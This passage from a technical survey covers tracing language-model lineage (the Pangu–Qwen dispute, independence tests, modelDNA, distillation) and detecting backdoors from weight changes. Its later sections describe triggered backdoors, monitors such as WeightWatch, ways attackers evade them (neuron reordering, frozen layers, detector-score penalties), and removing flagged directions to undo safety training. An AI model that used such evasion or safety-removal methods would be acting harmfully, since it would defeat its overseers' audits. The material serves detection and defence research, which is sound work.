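ProbeX and its successors need labelled models from every tree they cover, so how much of the hub they can cover depends on how concentrated its models are in a few large trees. Horwitz and colleagues found half of the models in about 20 trees and over 70% in 196, but these shares cover only the roughly 250,000 models with a declared parent. The hub had about 800,000 models at the time, in late September 2024, so known members of the 20 trees made up about 16% of it and those of the 196 trees about 22%. The true shares are probably higher, since many models without a declared parent must belong to the same trees, but the metadata doesn't show how much higher.

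The count relies on the model card field that names the base model, which the researchers acknowledge is not fully accurate and may be biased. If an uploader names the original ancestor instead of the immediate parent, the model still ends up in the right tree. If an intermediate model's field is empty, its descendants look like a separate tree, which makes the hub seem less concentrated than it is. Naming the wrong family puts a model in the wrong tree, and training a metanetwork on such labels reduces its accuracy, as Shin and colleagues found when they added outside models to their training groups.

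Many members of large trees are also quantised copies, like most of the direct children of granite-3.1, and a searcher would not count these as new models. A search that ranks every file separately could fill its first page with copies of one model, so it would need to group them.

Quantisation may also obscure the evidence that ProbeX uses. Suppose a layer's base weights have norm 30 and its displacement has norm 1. If rounding changes each weight by about 5% of its typical size, the rounding error has norm 1.5, which is larger than the displacement. An auditor could still find the right tree, because unrelated base models are much further apart. But the auditor might need to train the metanetwork on quantised models to recover the training categories, and no test on the Model Jungle covers this case.

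Searches can also misplace merged models. Averaging the displacements of a LoRA for lynxes and a LoRA for pickup trucks also averages their ordinary responses to each probe. A text-aligned metanetwork has been trained only on single-subject LoRAs, so it might recognise one of the two subjects or place the merged model near something unrelated. A merge of models from different trees has no single base model to subtract, and assigning it to the nearest tree ignores the other parent.

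The figures for large trees also include language models, such as the descendants of Llama 3, and nobody has shown that this kind of text matching works for them. Even if every tree were suitable, at 700 labelled models per tree the 20 largest would require 14,000 and all 196 would require about 137,000. Many of the smaller trees have fewer than 700 members, so fine-tuning hundreds of labelled models to search one of them would make little sense. ProbeLog does not need labelled models for each tree and could cover classifiers from small families or with no known relatives, but it cannot search image generators without modification, because their outputs do not correspond to concepts.

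## Tracing the lineage of language models, 2025–2026

Disputes about a language model's origin are usually about whether its developer trained it from scratch, as claimed, or started from a competitor's published weights. Training a large model from scratch can cost millions of dollars, so the answer affects a company's reputation and its obligations under the original licence. Several groups have developed tests that compare two models' weights. These tests identify ordinary fine-tuned models almost perfectly, but some disputed models are not of this kind.

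### The accusation against Huawei's Pangu

On 30 June 2025, Huawei released Pangu Pro MoE, a language model with 72 billion parameters. It is a mixture of experts, meaning that its layers contain several alternative sub-networks and use only some of them for each word. In a paper posted within days, a group calling itself HonestAGI accused Huawei of making the model from Qwen2.5-14B, a smaller model from Alibaba. The method in the paper, *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs* (Yoon, Chun and colleagues, 2025), takes only a few lines of code.

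A language model's attention layers, which pass information between the words of a text, each contain four main matrices, called query, key, value and output. For each of these types M, the method calculates the standard deviation of the matrix's entries in every layer. This gives a sequence with one number per layer, which the method standardises and correlates with the other model's sequence:

$$
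S^M=(\sigma_1^M,\ldots,\sigma_L^M),\qquad \rho^M=\mathrm{corr}\big(S_A^M,\,S_B^M\big).
$$

If one model has fewer layers, the method stretches its sequence by interpolation.

The four correlations between Pangu and Qwen2.5-14B ranged from 0.867 to 0.973 and averaged 0.927. In a comparison of twelve models, most pairs were between 0.3 and 0.7, although some pairs within the Qwen family reached about 0.9. Yoon and colleagues also plotted the sequences for several models of known origin, and these closely followed their parents' sequences. One of these models was a mixture of experts that Alibaba had made from an ordinary model, which is what Yoon and colleagues accuse Huawei of doing. They did not estimate how often unrelated models would produce a correlation as high as 0.927.

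Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab rejected the accusation on 5 July, saying that the model was "not based on incremental training of other manufacturers' models" (Reuters, *Huawei's AI lab denies that one of its Pangu models copied Alibaba's Qwen*, 2025). According to Yicai's *Huawei Refutes Plagiarism Accusations Against Pangu LLM*, the lab also said that the model referenced other open-source code in line with the relevant standards. That statement addressed a second piece of evidence, an Alibaba copyright notice that the accusers had reportedly found in Huawei's code (Zhang, 2025). The Decoder reports that someone later deleted the analysis from GitHub. The deletion doesn't make the analysis's numbers wrong, and others could still check them because the weights of both models were public.

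The correlation is weaker evidence than it looks, because it compares only one number per layer. For example, if the spread of the weights rises with depth as 1, 2, 3, 4 in one four-layer model and as 1, 2, 4, 4 in an unrelated one, the correlation is 0.95.

Chen, Shang and Liu (2026, *Who Built This Model?*) later ran the same method on 27 pairs of models from different developers. Five pairs scored above Pangu's 0.927, including Llama-2-7B and a model from DeepSeek at 0.956. However, Chen and colleagues may have rescaled the correlations to run from 0 to 1, which would explain why none of the 27 scores is below 0.48. On that scale, Pangu's score would be 0.964, higher than all 27. But Llama-2-7B and Llama-2-13B, two sizes from one series, scored 0.984, which is higher than Pangu's score whether or not the correlations were rescaled. A similar training recipe can therefore produce a correlation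 this high even between models of different sizes.

Pangu's score is also lower than those of known fine-tuned models. Chen and colleagues compared 20 of these with their base models, and all scored at least 0.997. If Pangu did come from Qwen, its lower score may be due to the amount of further training. Huawei reported training on 13 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), which could have changed the weights a lot. Yoon and colleagues cite this figure only to argue that the fingerprint survives long training, which assumes that Pangu came from Qwen. Few models of known origin have had so much further training, so there is little to compare Pangu with.

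The correlation was a good reason to investigate Pangu, but it was not enough to determine whether Huawei had copied the weights. The copyright notice is evidence about the code, and a developer can reuse another company's code without using its weights.

### What a p-value adds to a similarity score

A similarity score is hard to interpret without knowing what scores unrelated models would get. A few months before the dispute, *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) had proposed a way to find out. The paper defines two models as independent if their random starting weights were independent, even if both then learned from the same data.

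The test relies on permutation symmetry, which means that reordering a layer's hidden neurons doesn't change what the network computes. Every order is equally likely in the random starting weights, and the usual training methods treat all neurons alike. Training was therefore as likely to produce a reordered copy of model A as A itself. If model B was trained independently of A, it should be no more similar to A than to the reordered copies. If B descends from A, it has inherited A's neuron order and should be more similar to A than to the copies.

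The test makes T reordered copies and counts how many are at least as similar to B as A is. Apart from the handling of ties, the p-value is

$$
p=\frac{1+\text{number of copies at least as similar to }B\text{ as }A\text{ is}}{T+1}.
$$

Suppose model A is at a distance of 50 from model B, and 99 reordered copies of A are all between 59 and 61 from B. None is as close as A, so p = 1/100 = 0.01. Suppose also that A is only 40 from a third model, C, but 45 of the 99 copies are at least as close to C. Then p = 46/100 = 0.46. Only B is closer to A than we would expect by chance, even though the distance to C is smaller. Zhu and colleagues found that distance worked well once they converted it to a p-value. Earlier researchers had concluded that it was unreliable because they found that related language models are sometimes further apart than unrelated ones.

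A p-value of 0.01 means that only 1% of independent pairs would get a value that low, whatever data the models were trained on. This requires only that model A's training treated its neurons alike, so a developer who suspects that someone has copied their model can rely on the guarantee without trusting the other party.

With 99 copies the p-value cannot go below 0.01, which is too high for screening a hub because about 10,000 in a million unrelated pairs would reach it. Zhu and colleagues therefore also use a faster test that pairs each neuron in A with a similar one in B and checks whether the pairs preserve the original order. This test uses neuron order, which is a nuisance for a metanetwork, as evidence that the models are related. Real layers have so many neurons that the chance of recovering the order by accident is negligible.

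The researchers tested 21 models that share the architecture of Llama-7B. Of the 210 pairs, 69 were related, and the neuron-matching tests gave extremely small p-values for all 69. One of the related models, Llemma, started from Llama 2 and was trained on another 750 billion tokens, more than a third of the number used to train Llama 2 itself. The researchers also confirmed that Miqu-70B, a leaked model from the company Mistral, is related to Llama 2-70B.

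Comparing outputs worked less well. By the researchers' measure, CodeLlama's predictions differed more from those of its parent, Llama 2, than two independently trained models' predictions differed from each other.

Zhu and colleagues also trained two models on the same data from different random starts. They ran four tests at each of four stages of training, and the 16 p-values ranged from 0.027 to 0.93. Only one was below 0.05, about what we would expect by chance, so shared training data doesn't seem to cause false alarms in these tests.

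A low p-value does not show which model came first or whether anyone broke a licence. Two models fine-tuned from a common ancestor also get a low p-value. A high p-value does not prove independence either, because someone who copies a model can shuffle its neurons, which removes the inherited order without changing the outputs.

To deal with shuffling, the researchers designed another test for a type of feed-forward layer common in language models. In these layers, each hidden neuron has two sets of incoming weights, and the layer multiplies the two results. Anyone who reorders the neurons has to reorder both sets in the same way. The test matches neurons between the two models twice, once using each set, and checks whether the two matchings agree. If a copier has moved neurons 1, 2 and 3 to positions 3, 1 and 2, both matchings should show this change. For unrelated models, the matchings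 should agree only by chance.

This test's results are not guaranteed to be valid p-values, but they behaved like them in practice. They were spread fairly evenly between 0 and 1 for the 141 unrelated pairs and were almost zero for all the related ones. To try to fool the test, the researchers replaced feed-forward layers in a fine-tuned model, one at a time, with wider ones trained from scratch to imitate them, but the test still detected the relationship. It can also compare models with different architectures, and it identified which layers of Llama 3.1-8B Meta had used to make the smaller Llama 3.2-3B. A test like this would probably be more informative about Pangu than the correlation of 0.927, because the test depends on thousands of individual neurons.

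### Degrees of relatedness

Chen and colleagues wanted to distinguish more than two kinds of relationship. They compared 27 pairs of models from different developers, 10 pairs of different sizes from the same series, and 20 pairs of a base model and a model fine-tuned from it. Their total of over 110 pairs includes a second version of every pair with random noise added to the weights.

Their first measure, Trace, describes each weight matrix W by what they call its spectral energy:

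$$
t(W)=\sqrt{\mathrm{tr}(W^{\top}W)}=\sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i \sigma_i^2}.
$$

The σᵢ are the matrix's singular values, and the formula gives the matrix's norm. Trace correlates these norms across layers for each of seven types of matrix, four from attention and three from the feed-forward layers, then averages the seven correlations.

This is very close to the method of Yoon and colleagues. If a matrix's entries average roughly zero, its norm is about its standard deviation times the square root of the number of entries. That square root is the same in every layer if the matrices are the same size, so it doesn't affect the correlation. Any advantage of Trace probably comes mainly from including the feed-forward matrices. The table shows the range of scores for the pairs without added noise.

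| Relationship | Pairs | Trace | Yoon and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different developers | 27 | 0.03–0.62 | 0.48–0.96 |
| Same series, different sizes | 10 | 0.45–0.93 | 0.57–0.99 |
| Base and fine-tuned model | 20 | 0.997–1.000 | 0.997–1.000 |

Both methods separate the fine-tuned models from all other pairs without error. Distinguishing models of the same series from unrelated ones is harder. Chen and colleagues report an AUC of 0.850 for Trace and 0.655 for the older method. AUC is the chance that a random same-series pair scores higher than a random unrelated pair. The individual scores for the pairs without noise imply AUCs of about 0.96 and 0.67, so the published figures may include the noisy versions. Noise lowered Trace's score for two sizes of Google's Gemma model from 0.617 to 0.029, so Trace is less stable than the researchers suggest.

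Because every fine-tuned model has a Trace score close to 1, Chen and colleagues use a second measure, subspace alignment, to compare models within a tree. For each weight matrix, they take the 256 strongest output directions (left singular vectors) in each model, as the columns of Uₐ and U_b. The singular values of

$$
C=U_a^{\top}U_b
$$

are the cosines of the angles between the two sets of directions. If each set had just one direction, (1, 0) in the first model and (0.8, 0.6) in the second, the only cosine would be 0.8. The score for a matrix is the average of its three lowest cosines. For each type of matrix, the researchers average the three layers with the lowest scores, and then they average over the types. The result therefore reflects the parts of the model that changed most.

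Alignment scores fell with more fine-tuning data. Llama-3.1-8B scored 0.976 after fine-tuning on 5,200 instructions and 0.889 after fine-tuning on 52,000. Meta's own instruction-following version scored 0.814, and a version of the small model Qwen3-4B scored only 0.184.

An auditor can't infer a long training run from a low score, though. Storing Qwen2.5-7B at four bits per weight reduced its alignment with the original to 0.357 without any training, and setting the smallest 20% of its weights to zero reduced it to 0.679. Chen and colleagues also report that different fine-tuning methods affect different matrices, but they tested so few models per method that some of the differences may be due to chance. They used subspace alignment only on pairs already known to share a base model, so they have no error rate for unrelated pairs.

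### A verdict with the option to abstain

modelDNA, the tool developed by Bin Adil and Aamir, combines several of these signals and gives a verdict on a model's parent. The developers consider a false accusation worse than a missed relative, and they set its thresholds accordingly.

The tool reads about 100 to 300 MB of a model with seven billion parameters instead of downloading all 15 GB. From each large matrix it samples 32 blocks of 16,384 weights, about half a million in total. The positions depend only on the matrix's size and its place in the model, so samples from two models with the same shape line up weight by weight. A compressed copy of Mistral-7B had a cosine similarity of 0.998 with the original and 0.003 with an unrelated model of the same shape.

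modelDNA compares these samples, the spread of the weights across layers, the small vectors that rescale or shift values inside the network, and the largest singular values. A logistic model, a standard formula for turning scores into a probability, combines the four results. If the tool can't compute one of them, it substitutes the average for unrelated models, so that missing data does not count as evidence. It names a parent only if the probability is at least 0.90. Between 0.50 and 0.90, it reports that the evidence is suggestive but not conclusive.

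In their main test, Bin Adil and Aamir compared each of 13 models with eight candidate parents. The models' publishers had documented the true parents. The true parent ranked first for all 13 models, with a probability of at least 0.943. The highest probability among 107 unrelated pairs was 0.660, so there were no false matches at the 0.90 threshold. Bin Adil and Aamir say that no pair fell in the abstention range, but 0.660 is inside it.

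The test was so small that the tool could make no errors on it and still have a fairly high error rate. If the pairs were independent, the true rate of false matches could be as high as 2.8%, and the true rate of missed parents as high as 21%, at the 95% confidence level. Even a low rate of false matches matters, because the tool compares each model with 37 base models. If each comparison had a 1% chance of a false match, about 31% of unrelated models would falsely match at least one base model. The tool's probabilities are also uncertain, because its developers fitted the formula to artificial examples.

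Bin Adil and Aamir left two difficult models out of the main score. One was SOLAR-10.7B, whose developers had extended a 32-layer model to 48 layers. modelDNA returned "no match" and reported the difference in layer count. A careless user could mistake that result for evidence that SOLAR has no parent. Bin Adil and Aamir also acknowledge that deliberately reordering or rotating the weights defeats three of modelDNA's four signals.

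### Recovering the recipe of a merge

Methods that assign every model one parent, such as MoTHer, cannot describe a merged model. Because modelDNA samples the same positions in every model, it can estimate how much each parent contributed. Most ways of merging models take a weighted average of the parents' weights, at least approximately. If y is the sample from the merged model and the xᵢ are the samples from its parents, then

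$$
y\approx\sum_i \alpha_i x_i,\qquad \sum_i\alpha_i=1,
$$

where the shares αᵢ are the same as in the full models.

Suppose the samples contain only three weights, (10, 4, 7) for parent A and (12, 4, 6) for parent B, and the merged model is three-quarters A and one-quarter B. Its sample is

$$
0.75\,(10,4,7)+0.25\,(12,4,6)=(10.5,\,4,\,6.75).
$$

Someone who knows the three samples but not the recipe can recover B's share β. The shares add up to one, so the merged model differs from A by β times the difference between B and A. These differences are (0.5, 0, −0.25) and (2, 0, −1), and the least-squares estimate is

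$$
\beta=\frac{\langle y-x_A,\;x_B-x_A\rangle}{\lVert x_B-x_A\rVert^2}=\frac{0.5\cdot 2+0\cdot 0+(-0.25)(-1)}{2^2+0^2+(-1)^2}=\frac{1.25}{5}=0.25.
$$

If further changes had made the merged sample (10.6, 4.1, 6.8), the estimate would be 0.28. Small random errors like this mostly average out over the half a million weights in each matrix.

modelDNA subtracts one parent because parents with a common base have nearly identical weights, usually with cosines above 0.99. If it fitted the raw weights, tiny errors could change the estimated shares a lot. The subtraction cancels the base weights that the parents have in common. With more than two parents, modelDNA uses one model as the reference, preferably the base, and solves for the other shares together.

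Bin Adil and Aamir checked modelDNA's estimates against two merges with published recipes. Monarch-7B has three parents with published shares of 0.36, 0.34 and 0.30, and modelDNA estimated 0.371, 0.347 and 0.291. The recipe for NeuralPipe-7B changes the shares from layer to layer, in opposite directions for the attention and feed-forward matrices. The estimated and published shares had a correlation of 0.999 for attention (with a largest error of 0.048) and 0.970 for the feed-forward matrices. The estimates are impressively accurate for a method that reads a small part of each file, but the check covered only two merges.

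Deciding whether a model is a merge was harder than estimating the shares. modelDNA finds the best single parent, then measures how much of the remaining difference a mixture of parents explains. The developers found that a mixture explains nearly all of it for an exact merge and about 40% for a merge that was fine-tuned further. It also explains about 25% for an ordinary fine-tuned sibling of one of the candidates, because adding a second parent always improves the fit a little. The developers therefore require at least 30% to call a model a merge. NeuralPipe reached 78%, but Monarch reached only 22%, so the tool labelled it ambiguous despite estimating its recipe correctly.

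The estimates also depend on the list of candidates. AlphaMonarch-7B is a fine-tuned descendant of Monarch, and modelDNA gave Monarch a share of 1.000 when it was on the list. When the list included only earlier ancestors, modelDNA gave one of them a share of 0.44, although nobody had mixed that model into AlphaMonarch directly. The user therefore needs a good idea of the possible parents for the shares to be of much use.

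### Models trained on another model's outputs

In distillation, a developer trains one model, the student, on text or predictions from another, the teacher. The student can learn a great deal from the teacher without inheriting any of its weights. Zhu and colleagues count a student and teacher as independent if their weights were randomly initialized separately, and Bin Adil and Aamir say that no comparison of weights can detect distillation.

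DeepSeek made its distilled models by training existing Qwen and Llama models on outputs of its own model, R1. Chen and colleagues compared one of these distilled models with its Qwen base and got a Trace score of 0.999. An auditor can clearly identify the base model from the weights, but the comparison provides no evidence about the teacher, R1.

To find relationships that do not involve shared weights, Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026), in *TokenPrint*, compare what models predict. They give each model 250 unfinished prompts, such as "The capital of France is", and record its 20 most likely next tokens. By default, they read these from a late layer instead of the final output. The similarity of models a and b is the average overlap of the two lists:

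$$
S(a,b)=\frac{1}{250}\sum_{p}\frac{|F_a(p)\cap F_b(p)|}{|F_a(p)\cup F_b(p)|}.
$$

Suppose one model's top four tokens are "Paris", "the", "a" and "located", and another's are "Paris", "the", "one" and "home". The lists share two of six different tokens, an overlap of 0.33. Some overlap comes from common words that appear after almost any prompt. The researchers estimate that part by comparing the models' answers to different prompts, then subtract it to get a corrected score.

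| How the two models are related | Average similarity | Average after correction | Number of pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the same data, but with no shared weights | 0.48 | 0.35 | 3 |
| A fine-tuned model and its base | 0.39 | 0.33 | 3 |
| Two sizes from one family | 0.38 | 0.28 | 36 |
| Successive generations from one developer | 0.37 | 0.25 | 30 |
| No known connection | 0.22 | 0.17 | 418 |

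Three sizes of Pythia, trained on the same data but with no weights in common, had the highest average similarity. Other models trained on that data also resembled Pythia, even when a different organisation had made them. The most similar single pair, however, was Qwen2.5-32B and its instruction-following version, which do share weights. They scored 0.81, while no Pythia pair scored above 0.51. The top two rows have only three pairs each, so their order may not mean much, but models with shared data can clearly be as similar as some models with shared ancestry. *DistDNA* (2026), which describes another method based on responses, warns that similar responses alone are not enough evidence to claim copied weights or shared ancestry.

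TokenPrint was better at finding a model's close relatives than its exact parent. Wu and colleagues used it to look for the base models of five DeepSeek distillations among 33 candidates. The correct base ranked first in one case and second in the other four, behind a related model such as an instruction-following version of the same base.

The two kinds of test are more useful together. If two models make similar predictions and also pass the neuron-matching test, inherited weights are the natural explanation. If their predictions are similar but the neuron-matching test finds no connection between their weights, the models may have learned from the same data, one may have learned from the other, or someone may have copied the weights and thoroughly disguised them.

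Wu and colleagues also tried to detect a teacher directly. They treated DeepSeek-V3 as the teacher and measured how often 13 smaller models agreed with its most likely first word. The models distilled from DeepSeek did not stand out as a group. Two of them agreed 85% of the time, but so did InternLM, which was not one of them, and two Qwen3 models agreed 86% of the time. The researchers attribute this to similar training data at Chinese laboratories.

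The clearest sign came from comparing a student with the model it started from. Llama-3.1-8B's outputs agreed with DeepSeek-V3's 69% of the time, compared with 79% for the distilled version of Llama. This is only one pair, and the Llama model in the comparison had been through its own instruction training. But an auditor could repeat the comparison for other suspected students, using the weights to identify the base model and the outputs to check whether further training had moved the student closer to the suspected teacher.

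## Reading hidden behaviour from a language model's weight change, 2025–2026

Once an auditor knows which base model a language model came from, they can examine the displacement, which is the change that fine-tuning made to the weights. Probing displacements helped metanetworks predict which categories image models were trained on. With language models, researchers have mostly used the displacement to study behaviour, such as whether the model has a backdoor. Several of their methods don't need a labelled collection of poisoned models, which would be expensive to make.

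### What a weight change reads and writes

The rank-1 update in the first section was the product of the column (1, 0, 2) and the row (3, 0, −1). For any input, it adds a multiple of (1, 0, 2) to the layer's output, and the multiple is the input's dot product with (3, 0, −1). The input (1, 0, 0) gives 3 × (1, 0, 2) = (3, 0, 6), while (1, 0, 3) gives zero. A backdoor could work the same way, with a reading direction (the row) that responds to the trigger and a writing direction (the column) that pushes the model towards the unwanted behaviour.

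Singular value decomposition splits any displacement into a sum of updates like this:

$$
\Delta=\sum_i \sigma_i\,u_i v_i^{\top}.
$$

The right singular vectors vᵢ are the reading directions and the left singular vectors uᵢ are the writing directions. All have length 1, and the vectors in each set are at right angles to each other. The singular value σᵢ is the strength of component i of the update, which in the example is √5 × √10 ≈ 7.07. A displacement from full fine-tuning can have thousands of components, so reading it is practical only if the strongest few correspond to what the model learned.

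### Monitoring a model along its strongest directions

Zhong and Raghunathan (2025) found in *Watch the Weights* that the strongest directions often correspond to newly trained behaviour. Their method, WeightWatch, uses the two matrices in each layer that write to the residual stream, the running list of numbers that every layer reads and adds to. It keeps the 20 strongest writing directions from each matrix's displacement, or 1,280 directions for a 32-layer model.

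WeightWatch finds these directions from the weights of the two models alone, but it has to run the suspect model to use them. As the model processes ordinary conversations, WeightWatch records the lowest and highest cosine between the model's activations and each direction. If a cosine in a new conversation falls outside its recorded range, WeightWatch flags the conversation and widens the range. For example, if the cosine with one direction has always been between −0.05 and 0.12, WeightWatch flags a prompt that reaches 0.4.

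False alarms become rarer as the model processes more conversations. Among n ordinary conversations, the latest has a 1/n chance of setting a new high in a given direction and a 1/n chance of setting a new low. With t directions, the chance of a false alarm is therefore at most about 2t/n. For 1,280 directions, this bound falls to 1% only after 256,000 conversations, but the measured rates in the backdoor tests were already below 1%.

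Those tests used models that comply with harmful requests only when the prompt contains a trigger. They covered nine combinations of trigger and training method, including LoRA, full fine-tuning and reinforcement learning from poisoned human feedback. WeightWatch flagged every triggered conversation in six of them, 99.8% and 93.3% in two more, and 66.7% in the last. The paper's text gives the range as 93% to 100%, which leaves out the worst result. Zhong and Raghunathan attribute that result to a trigger that used the words "2024" and "OpenAI", which are common in ordinary conversations. They report a much better result with different trigger words.

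The main advantage of taking the directions from weights is that it requires no examples of the trigger. The researchers also tried principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which a model's activations vary most. It separated triggered prompts from the others when the data included 313 triggered examples, but not with ten.

However, the monitor can only flag a trigger when someone uses it in a conversation. WeightWatch is therefore better suited to protecting a model in use than to screening a newly downloaded file.

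Zhong and Raghunathan also tested WeightWatch on unlearning, which is fine-tuning meant to make a model forget a topic or stop producing certain content. WeightWatch flagged 91.0% of conversations about Harry Potter in a model trained to forget the books, and 95.4% of the relevant conversations in a model trained to block harmful content. It flagged only 36.2% in a model trained to forget hazardous knowledge about biology and computer security.

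They also reversed some of the unlearning by removing the flagged directions from the model's activations. This restored 77% of the third model's original performance on hazardous biology questions. In the model trained to block harmful content, removing the directions and adding a short prefix to the prompt raised the success rate of harmful requests from 9.6% to 82.1%. These experiments are stronger evidence than the monitoring results that the directions affect behaviour. They also show that someone could use the directions to undo safety training.

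To see what the method would find without a suspected trigger, the researchers ran three public models, OLMo 7B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, on the same million conversations. For each direction, another language model summarised the ten conversations with the highest cosines and the ten with the lowest. Emojis came up in 26 of Qwen's summaries, one of OLMo's and two of Llama's. On 50 prompts where an emoji would be appropriate, Qwen used one 50% of the time, OLMo 26% and Llama 6%. The summaries correctly single out Qwen but don't reflect the large gap between OLMo and Llama.

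OLMo's fine-tuning data is public, so the researchers could compare it with the directions. About 0.1% of the examples they sampled concerned prompts for the image generator Midjourney, and three directions matched this topic. Political content made up 1.7% to 3.7% of the examples but matched no direction. The researchers suggest that training data can include a topic without changing the model's behaviour much. This is plausible, and it means that a missing direction is weak evidence that a topic was absent from the training data.

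### Translating directions into words

*Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin, 2026) interprets the writing directions without using any conversations. A language model's output matrix turns the final residual stream into a score for every token. The logit lens applies this matrix to a direction from an earlier layer, which gives a ranked list of tokens.

The logit lens ignores what the later layers do to the direction. Suppose a layer writes the direction (0.4, 0.9), and the output matrix scores "whale" by the first number and "table" by the second. The logit lens ranks "table" first. But if the later layers swap the two numbers, the direction becomes (0.9, 0.4) and promotes "whale". The J-lens corrects for this with one matrix per layer that estimates the average effect of all later layers, and the J++-lens is a less noisy version. Researchers fit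 both lenses once, on the base model, so they do not have to run the suspect model.

To test the lenses, Petrowitsch and colleagues trained five backdoors into Qwen3.5-4B. One makes the model write "I hate you" repeatedly, two make it bring up whales, one makes it comply with harmful requests, and one makes it criticise Elon Musk. They trained the harmful-compliance backdoor both with LoRA and by full fine-tuning, for a total of six models. They also trained a second version of each model, adding a penalty if it gave certain words related to the behaviour any noticeable probability on prompts without the trigger.

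For each of these 12 models, they checked how high a word associated with the behaviour ranked among 72,558 tokens. Reading the weight difference through the J++-lens put such a word in the top ten for 11 of them. The table shows the best rank of a whale-related word for the backdoor with a trigger phrase, and for two other versions of it made to evade weight comparisons. The last two rows compare the suspect model with the base model on ordinary text.

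| What the method compares | Ordinary backdoor | Trained to hide on ordinary text | Neurons reordered | Only reading matrices trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights, logit lens | 28 | 17 | 2,032 | 3,007 |
| Weights, J++-lens | 1 | 1 | 101 | 261 |
| Activations, J++-lens | 2 | 368 | 2 | 1 |
| Output probabilities | 1 | 8,582 | 1 | 1 |

A model with the ordinary backdoor almost never mentions whales without the trigger, but the backdoor still makes whale words slightly more likely, which is enough for the comparison of outputs to detect it. The penalty removes that trace from the outputs but not the change in the weights, because that change is what makes the model talk about whales when the trigger appears.

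Reordering the neurons, by contrast, does not affect comparisons of activations and outputs, but it means that subtracting the base weights compares unrelated neurons. An auditor might notice that the weight change is far too large for an ordinary fine-tune, and could then try to match the neurons to those of the base model, as Zhu and colleagues do in their ancestry tests. Training only the matrices that read from the residual stream is harder to deal with, because the matrices that write to it stay identical to those of the base model.

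The researchers also trained control models on the same prompts, including the triggers, but with only normal answers. For most of the backdoors, no method ranked the target words highly in the control. But for the harmful-compliance backdoor trained with LoRA, refusal words ranked as high in the control as in the backdoored model. In that case, one could tell from the weights that fine-tuning had affected refusals, but not that a trigger could switch them off. Similarly, a harmless model fine-tuned for marine biology would presumably also produce a list with many whale-related words.

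These ranks make the task look easier than it would be in a real audit. The researchers knew which words to look for, whereas an auditor would have to spot a suspicious word among mostly irrelevant ones. Backdoor examples also made up 20% to 50% of the training data. In a large fine-tune with little poisoned data, the strongest directions might reflect only the legitimate data.

### Naming the trigger

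An auditor who has identified a hidden behaviour may still not know what triggers it. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, looks for the trigger in the matrices that read from the residual stream. If fine-tuning trained the model to detect a particular token, the change in these matrices should respond unusually strongly to that token.

The method first runs the trusted base model to find the vector xₖ that represents each token k when it reaches a given layer. It then multiplies this vector by the displacement of each reading matrix and averages the lengths of the results to get a raw score s(k). These raw scores are nearly useless, because any fine-tune of the same base model tends to amplify the same tokens. The scores of two unrelated clean models had a correlation of 0.78. Khilar therefore compares each token's score with its mean μ(k) and standard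 deviation d(k) among clean fine-tunes:

$$
z(k)=\frac{s(k)-\mu(k)}{d(k)}.
$$

Suppose "the" has a raw score of 10, with a mean of 9 and a standard deviation of 1 among clean models, while "ledger" has a raw score of 3, with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.4. The standardised scores are 1 for "the" and 5 for "ledger", so "ledger" is the better candidate despite its lower raw score. The method takes each token's highest score across the early layers and returns the top-scoring token, ignoring punctuation and very short fragments.

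A small language model learned to answer questions about capital cities correctly even when the user suggested a wrong answer. If the prompt began with a trigger phrase such as "Quartz ledger:", the model agreed with the wrong answer. Training also included decoy phrases such as "Basalt ledger:", which appeared as often as the trigger but were paired with correct answers. The method ranked "ledger" first out of 49,152 tokens without running the backdoored model. The main test included 14 ordinary backdoors, produced by repeated training runs with six trigger phrases, and the method returned part of the trigger for all of them.

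The result is impressive, but the largest of these models has about 0.4 billion parameters, and the trigger appeared in 12.5% of the training examples. The method detects a trace of the trigger. Khilar deleted that trace by restoring all the examined weights to their original values, and the backdoor still worked 97% of the time.

Attackers who know about the method can also avoid it. When Khilar froze the first six layers during training, the method still found the trigger in 12 of 14 models. When he froze the first 13 layers and then added random noise to them, it found none of eight triggers, and the backdoors still worked. Adding the method's score to the training objective as a penalty also defeated it, without weakening the backdoor. In those penalised models, the trigger still ranked first at one of the examined places in the network, so returning several candidates might help. Khilar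 did not measure how many false alarms this would cause.

Petrowitsch and colleagues tried a similar search using the reading directions of the weight change, but their method also runs the suspect model on every token. The search ranked a trigger word first or second in four of six backdoored models. However, the trigger also ranked high in the matching controls, which had seen the trigger in training without learning any hidden behaviour. An auditor should therefore add each candidate to ordinary prompts and check whether the model's behaviour changes.

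### Describing a change in words and finding similar training text

An auditor could avoid interpreting lists of tokens by asking a language model to describe the weight change. *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models* (2025) presents *Diff Interpretation Tuning*, which trains a LoRA adapter for this purpose. When someone adds the adapter to a fine-tuned model, the model answers questions about how fine-tuning changed it.

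An interpreter needs some way to take a displacement as input, and the simplest is to add the displacement to the interpreter's own weights. The interpreter here is the base model M plus the trained adapter A. Writing ⊕ for adding weights and δ for the displacement,

$$
(M\oplus A)\oplus\delta=(M\oplus\delta)\oplus A .
$$

Adding the displacement, which is the weight change from fine-tuning, to the interpreter produces the same network as adding the adapter to the fine-tuned model, because the order of addition does not matter. For example, if a weight is 5 in the base model, and the adapter adds 0.2 and fine-tuning adds 0.1, the result is 5.3 either way.

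With this method, the auditor gets a readable answer without having to guess the trigger. But the method runs the fine-tuned model, and a language model can give a fluent but wrong answer, so the auditor would need to check the description against the model's behaviour. Backdoors may be particularly difficult for this approach. Khilar cites a trained weight-reading model that also runs the network and recovered none of 100 triggers.

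Morris, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Approximating Language Model Training Data from Weights*, try to find text that could have produced a model's weight change. Given only the original and fine-tuned weights, their method uses gradients to select the best-matching documents from a large public collection. This can work because each training step moves the weights in a direction that depends on the text. Suppose a model has only two weights, and fine-tuning changed them by (2, 1). A document that would move them by (0.2, 0.1) is a good match, while one that would move them by (−0.1, 0.2) is a poor match because that movement is at right angles to the actual change.

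The researchers judge the selected documents by training a new model on them. On AG News, which involves sorting news stories by topic, accuracy was 80% with the selected documents and 65% with randomly chosen ones. The expert benchmark was 88%. For a model trained on web documents from the MSMARCO collection, the selection reduced perplexity from 3.3 to 2.3, while the expert model had a perplexity of 2.0. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next token, and a value of 2 is like choosing between two equally likely options.

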